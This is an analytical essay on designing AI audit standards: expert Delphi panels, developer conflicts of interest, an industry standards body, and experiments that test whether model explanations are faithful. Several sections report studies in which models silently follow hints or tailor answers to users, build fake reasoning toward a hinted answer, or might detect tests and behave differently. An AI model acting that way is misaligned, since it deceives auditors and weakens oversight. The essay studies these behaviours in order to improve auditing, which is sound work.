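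The conditions in the open letter are a reasonable starting point. Under them, an evaluation organisation should not be owned or controlled by a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. It should also disclose and reduce possible conflicts of interest. These conditions apply to organisations, but an organiser could ask each panellist about the same points, and also about any shares they hold in frontier companies.

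Medical panels already ask members to declare conflicts of interest. *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care* describes a German panel whose organisers chose 14 experts from 77 applicants, drew lots between equally qualified candidates, and required written declarations from everyone. Drawing lots is a good idea for an audit panel too, because it prevents both the organiser and the companies from picking the most agreeable candidate.

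Disclosing panellists' employers is more useful if the organiser also publishes the ratings by group. Readers can then at least see whether the result depended on the panellists who work for developers. If they know only that 21 of 30 panellists do, they can't work out what the result would have been without the conflict of interest.

The strictest option is to let developers advise but not vote. The raters in *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (2026) were five neurologists with no conflicts of interest related to the machine-learning tool whose recommendations they judged. An audit panel could add a step in which developers state, for each criterion, what resources it would take to meet, what access it would require and how a company could game it. The other panellists would read these statements before voting.

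This arrangement still gives developers a lot of influence. If a company says a test is impossible, outsiders without access to its models may have to take its word for it. The organiser could ask for evidence, such as how many runs the company tried and what they cost, and could invite a rival to comment. A claim the company won't support with evidence should carry little weight.

Taking away the developers' vote would also leave the panel not knowing how many of them consider a criterion reasonable. It would probably be better to let developers rate every criterion and to publish their ratings, but to count only the other panellists' ratings towards the threshold. Developers could also rate feasibility separately from importance. Nine voters would be too few, so the organiser should look for at least 40 panellists who are not developers, even if it takes longer.

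### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three developers may soon set audit standards without a panel of this kind. On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch had been reported by early December.

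The authority would give developers influence over the same kind of criteria, though it is not a Delphi and nothing reported about it involves anonymous ratings or repeated rounds.

The regulatory model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised equivalent for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

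The federal part was then dropped. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a draft executive order that did not win enough support within the Trump administration. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the heads of Meta and NVIDIA had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

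The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group had not yet decided whether the authority should test models itself or who could join. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to take part in the first round of evaluations.

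It is therefore unclear who would decide on a criterion for explanations. The best available guide is Hassabis's July proposal for a board that, according to Fortune (2026), would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, presumably alongside the AI companies. The board could be balanced or dominated by developers, depending on how many seats each group gets and how many votes a decision needs. The September plan may not keep this board.

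The list of possible leaders doesn't settle the matter either. Its candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Some of those listed had not been approached. Christiano's two roles show why an organiser can't sort panellists into "developers" and "others" by job title alone.

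Hassabis, who supports a FINRA for AI, argued that industry would have to provide most of its funding so that it could attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that such a body could update its benchmarks faster than a government agency can make rules, while the government would keep the final say over what becomes binding. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* responds to the objection that industry would capture the body by arguing that every form of regulation runs this risk. It says companies already influence policy by lobbying out of public view, and a supervised body would replace some of that with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a role.

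This is a good argument for a supervised body, but the companies are now planning an unsupervised one. According to a Lawfare article that favours the FINRA model, that model differs from voluntary self-regulation in having legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The September plan explicitly lacks government oversight, and no law has given the planned body authority. It would still have industry funding and technical skill, but without the public check that was supposed to make them safe.

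Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest too. According to 李, some people in the industry also fear that the authority could keep competitors, especially open-source developers, out of standard-setting. Austin (2026) complains more broadly in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are deciding how to govern AI without being accountable to the public.

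As Gomez's accusation suggests, developers with a majority could also make a criterion too strict, a danger the vote arithmetic leaves out. Suppose the authority requires 10,000 reruns for every disputed explanation. A company with its own data centres could afford this, but a small competitor might not, and an auditor might learn little after the first few hundred runs. Three large companies could support such a rule and appear cautious. A panel should therefore count small and open-source developers as their own group and publish their ratings separately.

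Certifying auditors could give the authority further influence. An auditor who strictly interprets the authority's criterion for an "adequate explanation" could also depend on the authority for permission to work. The Cato Institute points out that proposals for an AI FINRA often combine rule-making, auditing, investigation and enforcement, functions that raise different legal concerns. When auditing explanations, it would be safer if the certifying body could not overrule auditors' findings and developers could not vote on whether a particular auditor keeps its certificate.

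The authority could still use a Delphi to draft its criteria. The three companies could pay for it and supply engineers to answer questions about feasibility, while an outside organiser chose the voters and published the results by group. If the board rejected or weakened a criterion, it would have to explain why. The companies would keep control of the final text, but everyone could see where they departed from the panel.

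None of this is likely to be ready by the time Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hire the external auditors they promised under the White House accord, a pledge Stan describes as voluntary. Unless somebody publishes a common criterion first, each auditor will probably have to work out with the developer paying for the audit what counts as an adequate explanation.

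## Audit experiments that test explanations by intervention

An auditor who can check an explanation against the model has less reason to worry about who sat on the panel. The health-AI panel wanted explanations to be faithful, but an auditor can only find out whether a particular explanation is faithful by testing the model.

### Keeping the cited evidence, then removing it

An intervention test has two parts. Suppose a model receives ten facts and its explanation cites three. The auditor first gives the model only those three. If the output stays the same, the cited evidence is sufficient. The auditor then gives the model only the other seven. If the output changes, the cited evidence is necessary.

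The auditor needs both halves. A model that gives the same answer to everything passes the first half whatever its explanation cites, and fails only the second. But a true explanation can also fail the second half if the uncited facts would have led to the same output by themselves, as with the disk warning that appeared in two places. An explanation that cites all ten facts will usually pass both halves, so the auditor also has to limit how much it may cite.

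Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, ran both halves on a system that uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to detect attacks on power-grid equipment. The researchers reduced each network message to six short tokens, such as the type of command and the time since the previous message. GPT-4o labelled each message "normal" or "critical". In a separate step, it explained the label by copying the tokens that supported it, and suggested one change that would reverse it.

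When the model saw only the cited tokens, it kept its label without losing confidence in 95.64% of cases. When it saw only the uncited tokens, it changed its label in 73.15%. The second figure hides a large difference between the two labels. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

| Original label | Messages | Label changed after removal of the cited tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 169 | 161 (95%) |
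| Normal | 129 | 57 (44%) |
| Total | 298 | 218 (73%) |

The explanations of "normal" labels may not be false. If the model labels a message normal whenever nothing looks alarming, removing a few harmless tokens won't change the label. Then no particular token caused the label, and an explanation that has to cite tokens can't express this. An auditor who applied the necessity test strictly would reject most of these explanations, including any for attacks the model had missed.

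Some of the labels may also have changed because the input was damaged. A message with half its parts missing looks odd, and the instructions told GPT-4o to treat malformed commands as critical. Kong and colleagues found that the model lost more confidence when more cited tokens were missing (0.084 on average for one token and 0.200 for three), but either effect could explain this. They don't report what happens when they remove the same number of uncited tokens. An auditor should always run that comparison, because it would separate the two effects.

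All the explanations passed the formal checks, since each had the right format and quoted tokens that appeared in the message. But the change that the model suggested reversed the label only 23.43% of the time, so a checklist of formal requirements would have accepted many explanations that were wrong about what would have changed the decision.

### Causes that nobody planted

A long conversation is harder to analyse than a six-token message because an auditor first has to guess which of its many features mattered. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to make these guesses. The agent looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to prompts, most of which came from real users. It then edited the prompt to test a possible cause and counted how often the behaviour recurred in 30 new responses.

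In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2. Cost therefore doesn't justify leaving an explanation untested for short conversations, though it may when the test requires rerunning a day-long agent task.

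The agent also wrote an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say these explanations are often compelling, but they think many are partly wrong, so they used only the measured effects of the edits as evidence. Auditors would benefit from doing the same.

The researchers also tested three tools that translate a model's activations into something readable. They asked another AI model to predict which edits would change a behaviour, and its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool stated the connection for 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

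This result is discouraging for auditors who hope to read explanations directly from a model's internals. But the two main target models were fairly small, and similar tools have helped researchers find quirks that others had deliberately trained into a model. The tools were also limited to reading activations. In the invented case of the deleted file, the researcher intervened by suppressing a pattern and saw the behaviour stop, which is much stronger evidence.

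A model's account of itself may not deserve special authority either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, which suggests that neither used private knowledge of its own workings. Earlier studies disagree on this point.

### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

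Researchers can also plant a factor and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. This catches omissions, which an auditor can easily miss by testing only the factors an explanation cites.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received a clue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some clues stated the view, while others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. When an answer matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

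All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's view. When both conditions applied, about 25% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers at the lower of its two reasoning settings matched the user's view without any record of tailoring. This matters for audits of agents because agents get much of their information through tools.

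Gema and colleagues found that telling the models to say which sources had shaped their answers helped only some of them. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models began leaving out more of the clues in user messages.

Some answers probably matched the user's view by coincidence, in which case the model had nothing to disclose. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. But if clues from tools influenced fewer answers, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches for those clues, which could explain part of the gap.

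The measured rate at which models' reasoning acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the judge. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then used two automated methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One used Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The other began with a keyword search and passed unclear cases to three other models.

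| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79% | 88% |
| All of these | 70% | 83% |

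The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in the same text depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the keyword search and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments.

Young took the types of hint from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that the Anthropic researchers found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured 75% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single faithfulness rate unless they also know how it was tested.

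Which text the auditor reads also matters. A rough keyword count found the hints in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers to multiple-choice questions may leave little room for reasons. Some developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside auditor can't tell whether an omission comes from the reasoning or from the summary.

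Hint tests may overstate how unfaithful a model's written reasoning is. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) repeats this warning but argues that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. A model can follow a hint with little reasoning, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. An auditor might therefore trust a model's written reasoning more when it works through a difficult proof than when it deletes a file.

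Even a calculation can be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the result would be 4. A reader who saw only the steps could have mistaken them for an ordinary solution.

### Evidence from the wrong case

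Whoever writes the audit report also has to use the evidence properly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this by having a small AI model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies using different packages of evidence. One package contained key sentences from the passage. Another contained readings from inside a second small model as it processed the passage, such as labels for the concepts that seemed to be active. A third combined the two. For a fourth, Yoo used internal readings from a different passage without telling the writer.

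Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. High scores are good, except for misuse of evidence.

| Evidence package | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

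The writer hardly distinguished between relevant and irrelevant readings. It cited 93% of the available concept labels when they came from the right passage and 96% when they came from the wrong one. All 60 reports with planted evidence received the worst possible score for misuse. But 39 of them still scored at least 4 for correctness, because the writer could read the passage for itself, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. (The 39 is approximate. In a check on 20 passages, two reviewers gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time.)

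Reports based on both internal readings and key sentences were the most useful, and almost as well grounded as reports based on key sentences alone. The combined package was also much larger, with about 23 items against 3, so its size may explain some of the benefit. Yoo never planted irrelevant readings in it, so it is unknown whether the key sentences would have kept the writer from misusing them. Key sentences alone did nearly as well with no misuse, but the writer had no internal readings to misuse.

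The study is about interpreting policy documents and doesn't test human auditors or large models, but its control is easy to reuse. Before relying on a human or AI auditor, an organiser could attach evidence from another case to a few explanations and count how many of these mismatches the auditor notices.

### Agreement with wrong advice

People can also be too accepting. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Each clinician reviewed predictions for ten patients, with three types of explanation for each. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not that half were.

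Their average compliance with the predictions was 86%. If compliance means agreeing with the prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), even if they accepted all the correct ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the agreement. Bergomi and colleagues do cite earlier research in which persuasive explanations of wrong advice led to unwarranted trust.

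The clinicians liked charts of how much each factor had contributed best, for their simplicity. They also tended to rate explanations as more helpful for deciding when they found them easier to understand. These ratings don't measure whether an explanation was faithful. Even a faithful explanation wouldn't make the advice right, because it could accurately describe bad reasons, though an auditor would still count it as a good explanation.

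The clinicians' answers and the similar results in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* are fairly good evidence that a panel's high rating can't replace a test.

### How much access helps

An auditor can test an explanation by editing the input, without access to the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues measured what deeper access adds in three other tasks.

When an auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, seeing the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor also had enough computing power.

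Goyal and colleagues tested how well a detector could catch a developer who passes off one response as another. They measured the chance that the detector rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the detector stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

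The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the models' internals. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers improved the score by almost nothing, so an auditor could reasonably ask the developer for access to one layer and no other internals.

These scores are for the type of lie the detector was trained on. With full access and all the data, it averaged 0.99 on that type but only 0.67 on others. For one new type, more access made the detector worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to the old one. A detector that works well in a demonstration could therefore fail on the explanation an auditor cares about. A false explanation also may not be a lie, since the model may be unable to give a more accurate one.

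### What a panel can settle

The first column below lists questions that experiments can answer, so a panel's vote on them would only be a guess at the result. The second column lists questions that experiments can inform but not answer.

| Question of fact | Question of threshold or purpose |
|---|---|
| How much less often does the output occur without the cited factor? | How large a drop is enough to support the explanation? |
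| How often does the test accept false explanations or reject true ones? | Which error is worse, and how many of each are tolerable? |
| Does the reasoning mention the hint? | Is a mention enough, or must the reasoning say that the hint affected the answer? |
| Do explanations of some outputs fail more often? | Must each type of output pass separately? |
| How much does deeper access improve the audit? | What should the auditor conclude if the developer refuses it? |

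In their experiments, Karvonen and colleagues counted a factor as a cause if editing it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the change was at most 15. They discarded everything in between. This is sensible for researchers who want clear examples, but an auditor can't discard a disputed explanation just because the result falls between the two thresholds.

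In the deleted-file case, if removing the supposed duplicate reduced deletions from 92 in 100 runs to 40, the 52-point drop would just pass a 50-point threshold. But with 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true drop could easily be 45. With 30 runs of each, the margin would be about 20 points. A panel therefore has to decide whether the measured drop must reach 50 points or the auditor must be confident that the true drop does. After that, the number of runs can be calculated, so the panel need not vote on it.

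The right threshold can depend on what the explanation is for. If a panel required labels to change in 70% of necessity tests, GPT-4o's explanations in the power-grid study would pass overall but fail badly for "normal" labels. An operator who mainly wants to know why an alarm went off could accept that, but an investigator who wants to know why the system missed an attack could not, because the model labels missed attacks "normal".

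Panellists can still help with the factual questions before anyone runs the test. Someone who trains models may suggest a cause the auditor hadn't considered, or notice that an edit changes two things at once. These contributions are useful because the auditor can check them.

Some explanations have no clean test. A developer might say that a model behaved well because it had recognised an evaluation, even though its reasoning never mentioned this. The auditor can't delete that recognition from the prompt, and any edit that makes the situation look more real may change other things too. Karvonen and colleagues think tools for reading a model's internals would be most valuable in such cases, but these are also the cases where nobody can check the tools. A panel's vote can't test the explanation either, even if it is unanimous, but the panel can decide how auditors should report it, for instance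 as "plausible but untested", and whether a company may rely on it in a safety claim.

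## A worked Delphi for one explanation criterion in a frontier audit

The panel, votes and comments in this example are invented. The audit question is whether an auditor may rely on a model's explanation of a harmful action, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The panel has 36 members, with nine each from developers, outside evaluators, regulators and researchers who study explanations. In round 1 they answer an open question about what such an explanation must contain, and the organiser turns one answer into a criterion: "The explanation names a factor which, when changed, changes the output."

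From round 2, the panellists vote to accept or reject the criterion. Before the first vote, the organiser publishes two rules that the criterion must meet. The 80% rule requires at least 29 of the 36 panellists to accept it, and the group rule requires at least seven of the nine people in every group to accept it. The organiser stops once the criterion has met both rules twice with the same wording.

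### The votes

| Votes to accept | Round 2, original wording | Round 3, new wording | Round 4, same wording as round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (9) | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Outside evaluators (9) | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Regulators (9) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explanation researchers (9) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Whole panel (36)** | 30 (83%) | 31 (86%) | 31 (86%) |
| **Everyone except developers (27)** | 25 (93%) | 23 (85%) | 24 (89%) |
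| 80% rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Group rule | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In round 2 the criterion fails the group rule because four developers reject it. They comment that auditors often can't run the test because the original environment no longer exists or the company doesn't let outsiders rerun the model, so the organiser adds "where the auditor's access permits the test" to the end of the criterion.

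The new wording passes both rules in round 3. Its 86% support can't be read as a rise from the earlier 83%, because the two percentages belong to different criteria. Round 3 is the first measurement of the new criterion, so the panel votes on exactly the same words in round 4 to test whether agreement is stable.

Among panellists who don't work for developers, support fell from 93% to 85% when the organiser added the clause. Support among the outside evaluators, who would have to apply the criterion, fell from nine votes to seven, the fewest the group rule allows. If the organiser had excluded the votes of developers' employees, the original wording would have passed in round 2.

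### Who changed their votes

The totals for rounds 3 and 4 could result from as few as two people changing their votes or as many as ten, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The organiser therefore has to publish each vote change.

| Group | Accepted twice | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | Rejected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Outside evaluators | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
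| Regulators | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation researchers | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 28 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Six people switched, and 28 of the 36 (78%) accepted the criterion both times, one person short of 80%. The criterion still passes because the rules apply to each round separately, but an auditor who relies on it should know how close the result was. Cohen's kappa is 0.30, which is only "fair". With the same totals in each round, it would have been 0.77 if two people had switched and −0.16 if ten had.

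The panellists' reasons can change how a reader interprets a switch. The evaluator who returned to accepting the criterion in round 4 writes, "The access clause is still a mistake, but I don't want to hold up the standard." This counts as a vote to accept, but the evaluator gave way without being persuaded. One of the developers who switched to rejecting it writes that the company's lawyers now read the clause as a promise to provide access, which suggests that the employer influenced the vote.

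The same 36 people vote in every round of this example. The organiser has to say so, because the table of votes would look the same if three of the four developers who rejected the original wording had left after round 2 and their companies had sent more agreeable colleagues. For each group and round, the organiser should report how many people were invited, answered, left and joined, and why people left.

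### ACCORD and DELPHISTAR

Two reporting guidelines cover much of this. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) explains a 35-item checklist for consensus studies in health research. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a 38-item guideline for Delphis in those fields. Neither binds an AI panel, and both concern what organisers should report, so a badly designed Delphi could comply with them.

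| What to report | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR | In the invented Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of consensus | Yes, with reasons | Yes | 29 of 36, and 7 of 9 in every group |
| Rule for stopping | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Two passes with the same wording |
| Whether agreed items stay in later rounds | Yes | No separate item | Yes, in round 4 |
| Number of panellists in each round | Yes | Yes | 36 |
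| Changes in wording, with reasons and timing | Yes | No separate item | Access clause, added after round 2 |
| Panellists' conflicts of interest | Yes, and how the organisers managed them | No agreement to require this | Nine work for developers |
| Number of people who switched | No separate item | No separate item | 6 |

Logullo and colleagues note that individuals can change their positions while the overall level of agreement stays the same, and that keeping agreed items in later rounds lets researchers check stability. But an organiser could follow both guidelines without ever disclosing the six switches.

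DELPHISTAR itself came out of a three-round Delphi, in which an item needed high ratings from 75% of the panel. The panel shrank from 91 people to 69 and then 56. An item on how organisers deal with refusals and dropouts received 41 of 56 votes (73%), one vote short of the threshold. An item on panellists' competence, which gave conflicts of interest as one of its examples, also ended at 73%. Niederberger and colleagues removed 38 items from the questionnaire once the panel had agreed on them, so it is unknown whether that agreement would have held in another vote.

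For a panel that includes developers, ACCORD is the better starting point because it covers conflicts of interest. Logullo and colleagues describe a clinical guideline for which 38% of the experts declared personal financial interests and could not vote on certain treatment recommendations. Logullo and colleagues also suggest that a panel may want a higher threshold when a bad decision could do severe harm, as with infection control in surgery. By that reasoning, 80% may be too low for a criterion about harmful actions.

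### What the access clause gives away

Under the original wording, an explanation meets the criterion only if changing the factor it names changes the output. The new wording lets the auditor skip this test if access doesn't permit it, and the developer usually controls access. Suppose a developer discloses 20 harmful actions and lets the auditor rerun five of them. If the explanations for those five pass, the developer can say that all 20 explanations meet the criterion, although the auditor tested only five. The developer could also run the tests privately first and then grant access to the five that had passed.

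Readers of the audit might not notice if an evaluator skipped a test for lack of access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven specified the access and other resources that the evaluators had, so readers of the other 13 could not have told whether this had happened. Reporting may have improved since then.

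The developers' comments combined two problems. Sometimes nobody can rerun an action, for example because it took place on an outside system that has since changed. In other cases, the developer could allow a rerun but refuses. An exemption is reasonable when a rerun is impossible, though the explanation would still be untested, but it would reward a developer for refusing a rerun that is possible.

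The organiser could have left the criterion unchanged and asked separately what the auditor should conclude when the test can't be run. Panellists could have chosen between accepting the explanation, recording it as untested and rejecting it. The four developers might then have accepted the original criterion, and the answers to the separate question would have shown which panellists wanted to accept untested explanations.

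After round 4, the simplest repair is to replace the access clause with this sentence: "If the auditor cannot run the test, the explanation counts as untested, and the developer may not rely on it in a safety claim." The panel would have to vote twice on this wording too, in rounds 5 and 6. Two more rounds are a lot of work for one sentence, but without it the criterion exempts the explanations that a developer least wants tested.

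### Twelve explanations with known causes

To check whether the criterion separates true explanations from false ones, the organiser gives two auditors 12 specimens and doesn't tell them which explanations are true.

The organiser has to know the true causes from how the specimens were made. For instance, the organiser could train a model to delete a file whenever a certain phrase appears. Finding the causes by changing one input at a time would be circular, because the criterion relies on the same test.

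The table shows what happens if the auditors apply each wording literally. In the last column, the developer allows tests on half the specimens of each kind, and the auditors accept any explanation they can't test.

| What the explanation names | Specimens | Accepted, original wording | Accepted, with the access clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real cause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A plausible but false cause | 4 | 0 | 2 |
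| One of two real causes, either of which is enough alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the user's request | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the original wording, the auditors reject all four false explanations, but also the two true ones that name only one of two sufficient causes.

The last row shows a worse fault in the criterion. Suppose the model says, "I deleted the file because you asked me to tidy the folder." It would have deleted nothing without that request, so the explanation meets the criterion, but the auditor still doesn't know why the model deleted this particular file. All 36 panellists could easily miss this when they read the criterion on its own. One remedy is to require a factor that explains why the model took this action instead of completing the task harmlessly.

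With the access clause, two of the four false explanations pass. If the developer could choose which six specimens the auditors tested, it could pick the four that name the real cause and the two that name only the request, and the auditors would then accept all 12.

If the two auditors reach different verdicts on the same specimen, the wording probably leaves something open, such as how large a change in the output has to be. The organiser should run this check before round 2. Otherwise the panel may spend three rounds voting on a criterion that the organiser then has to rewrite.

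### A second panel

The organiser then recruits another 36 people from the same four groups. They receive the same wording and background material and vote under the same rules, but never see the first panel's votes or comments. If they also accept the criterion, the first panel's result is more credible.

A different verdict is harder to interpret because each group is so small. Suppose that 80% of the suitable people in each group would accept the criterion. If people vote independently, nine chosen at random will include at least seven supporters 74% of the time. The criterion is accepted only if all four groups reach seven, which happens 30% of the time (0.74 to the fourth power). Two panels drawn from the same pool would therefore reach opposite verdicts 42% of the time.

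Even if 90% of suitable people supported the criterion, two panels would disagree 31% of the time. With 18 people in each group and 14 votes required, this rate would fall to 19%. An organiser who can find enough people should therefore use larger groups, especially if a single group can block a criterion.

The votes within each group can be more informative than the overall verdict. Suppose only four of the nine evaluators on the second panel accept the access clause. If 80% of evaluators really supported it, a result that low would occur about 2% of the time. The organiser could reasonably suspect that some evaluators on the first panel gave way, like the one who didn't want to hold up the standard, and should then publish both results and treat the clause as disputed.

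### When the criterion expires

Logullo and colleagues write that a consensus recommendation is valid for the time, place and population for which a panel produced it, and that organisers may need to repeat the exercise at set intervals. But ACCORD has no separate item for an expiry date. Organisers who update an earlier consensus have to explain why, but they do not have to say in advance when an update will be due.

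Audit cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues, are a structured format for reporting the context of an AI evaluation, including who carried it out, with what access, and who paid. One entry is for "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make the evaluation out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, new system components or a different deployment context. The checklist also has an item for how long the evaluation should remain relevant without updates. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined explicitly stated obsolescence criteria.

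Audit cards cover findings, such as that a particular explanation of a model's action passed a test, and findings can go out of date quickly. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name, gender and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available through the same route a year later. Its name and the prompts were the same, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

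This is only one model, and Facchini can't establish what caused the change. The study is also about bias, but explanations of individual outputs probably depend at least as much on the exact model version. An auditor also can't rely on the model's name to detect a change. Since October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

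The preference for elite universities appeared in every model Facchini tested, including the newer ones. General patterns can outlast specific measurements, and a criterion should likewise outlast the findings that auditors make with it. A criterion that requires explanations to cite a factor that changes the output doesn't automatically become wrong when a new model is released. But it could stop working if, for example, new models detect that the auditor's reruns are tests and behave differently in them.

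Findings and criteria therefore need different expiry rules. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a strict precedent for findings in aviation. Under the DO-330 standard, approval of a software tool lapses after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. AI governance documents, by contrast, are implicitly valid forever. Under a similar rule for audits, a finding about an explanation would lapse when the model changed unless the developer showed that the change didn't matter.

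Some changes are too small to justify repeating everything. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, a review date, an optional final expiry date and the changes that would invalidate it. Depending on the change, the auditor might only record it, have someone confirm that the evidence still holds, or run the test again.

For the criterion itself, the organiser of the invented Delphi could set two conditions for a new vote:

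- Twelve months have passed since round 4.
- A developer has released a major new model, and auditors who repeat the 12-specimen check on it get different results.

This combination follows the advice in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) to reassess at planned intervals and after important changes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly calls for triggers set in advance and criteria for deciding whether an evaluation is still valid for a new model.

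The 12-month period is a convention. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that in 40 publications and other records, the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. That is a reason to keep the period short, but the sample was not random, and the paper warns that a model's age alone doesn't show whether a result still holds.

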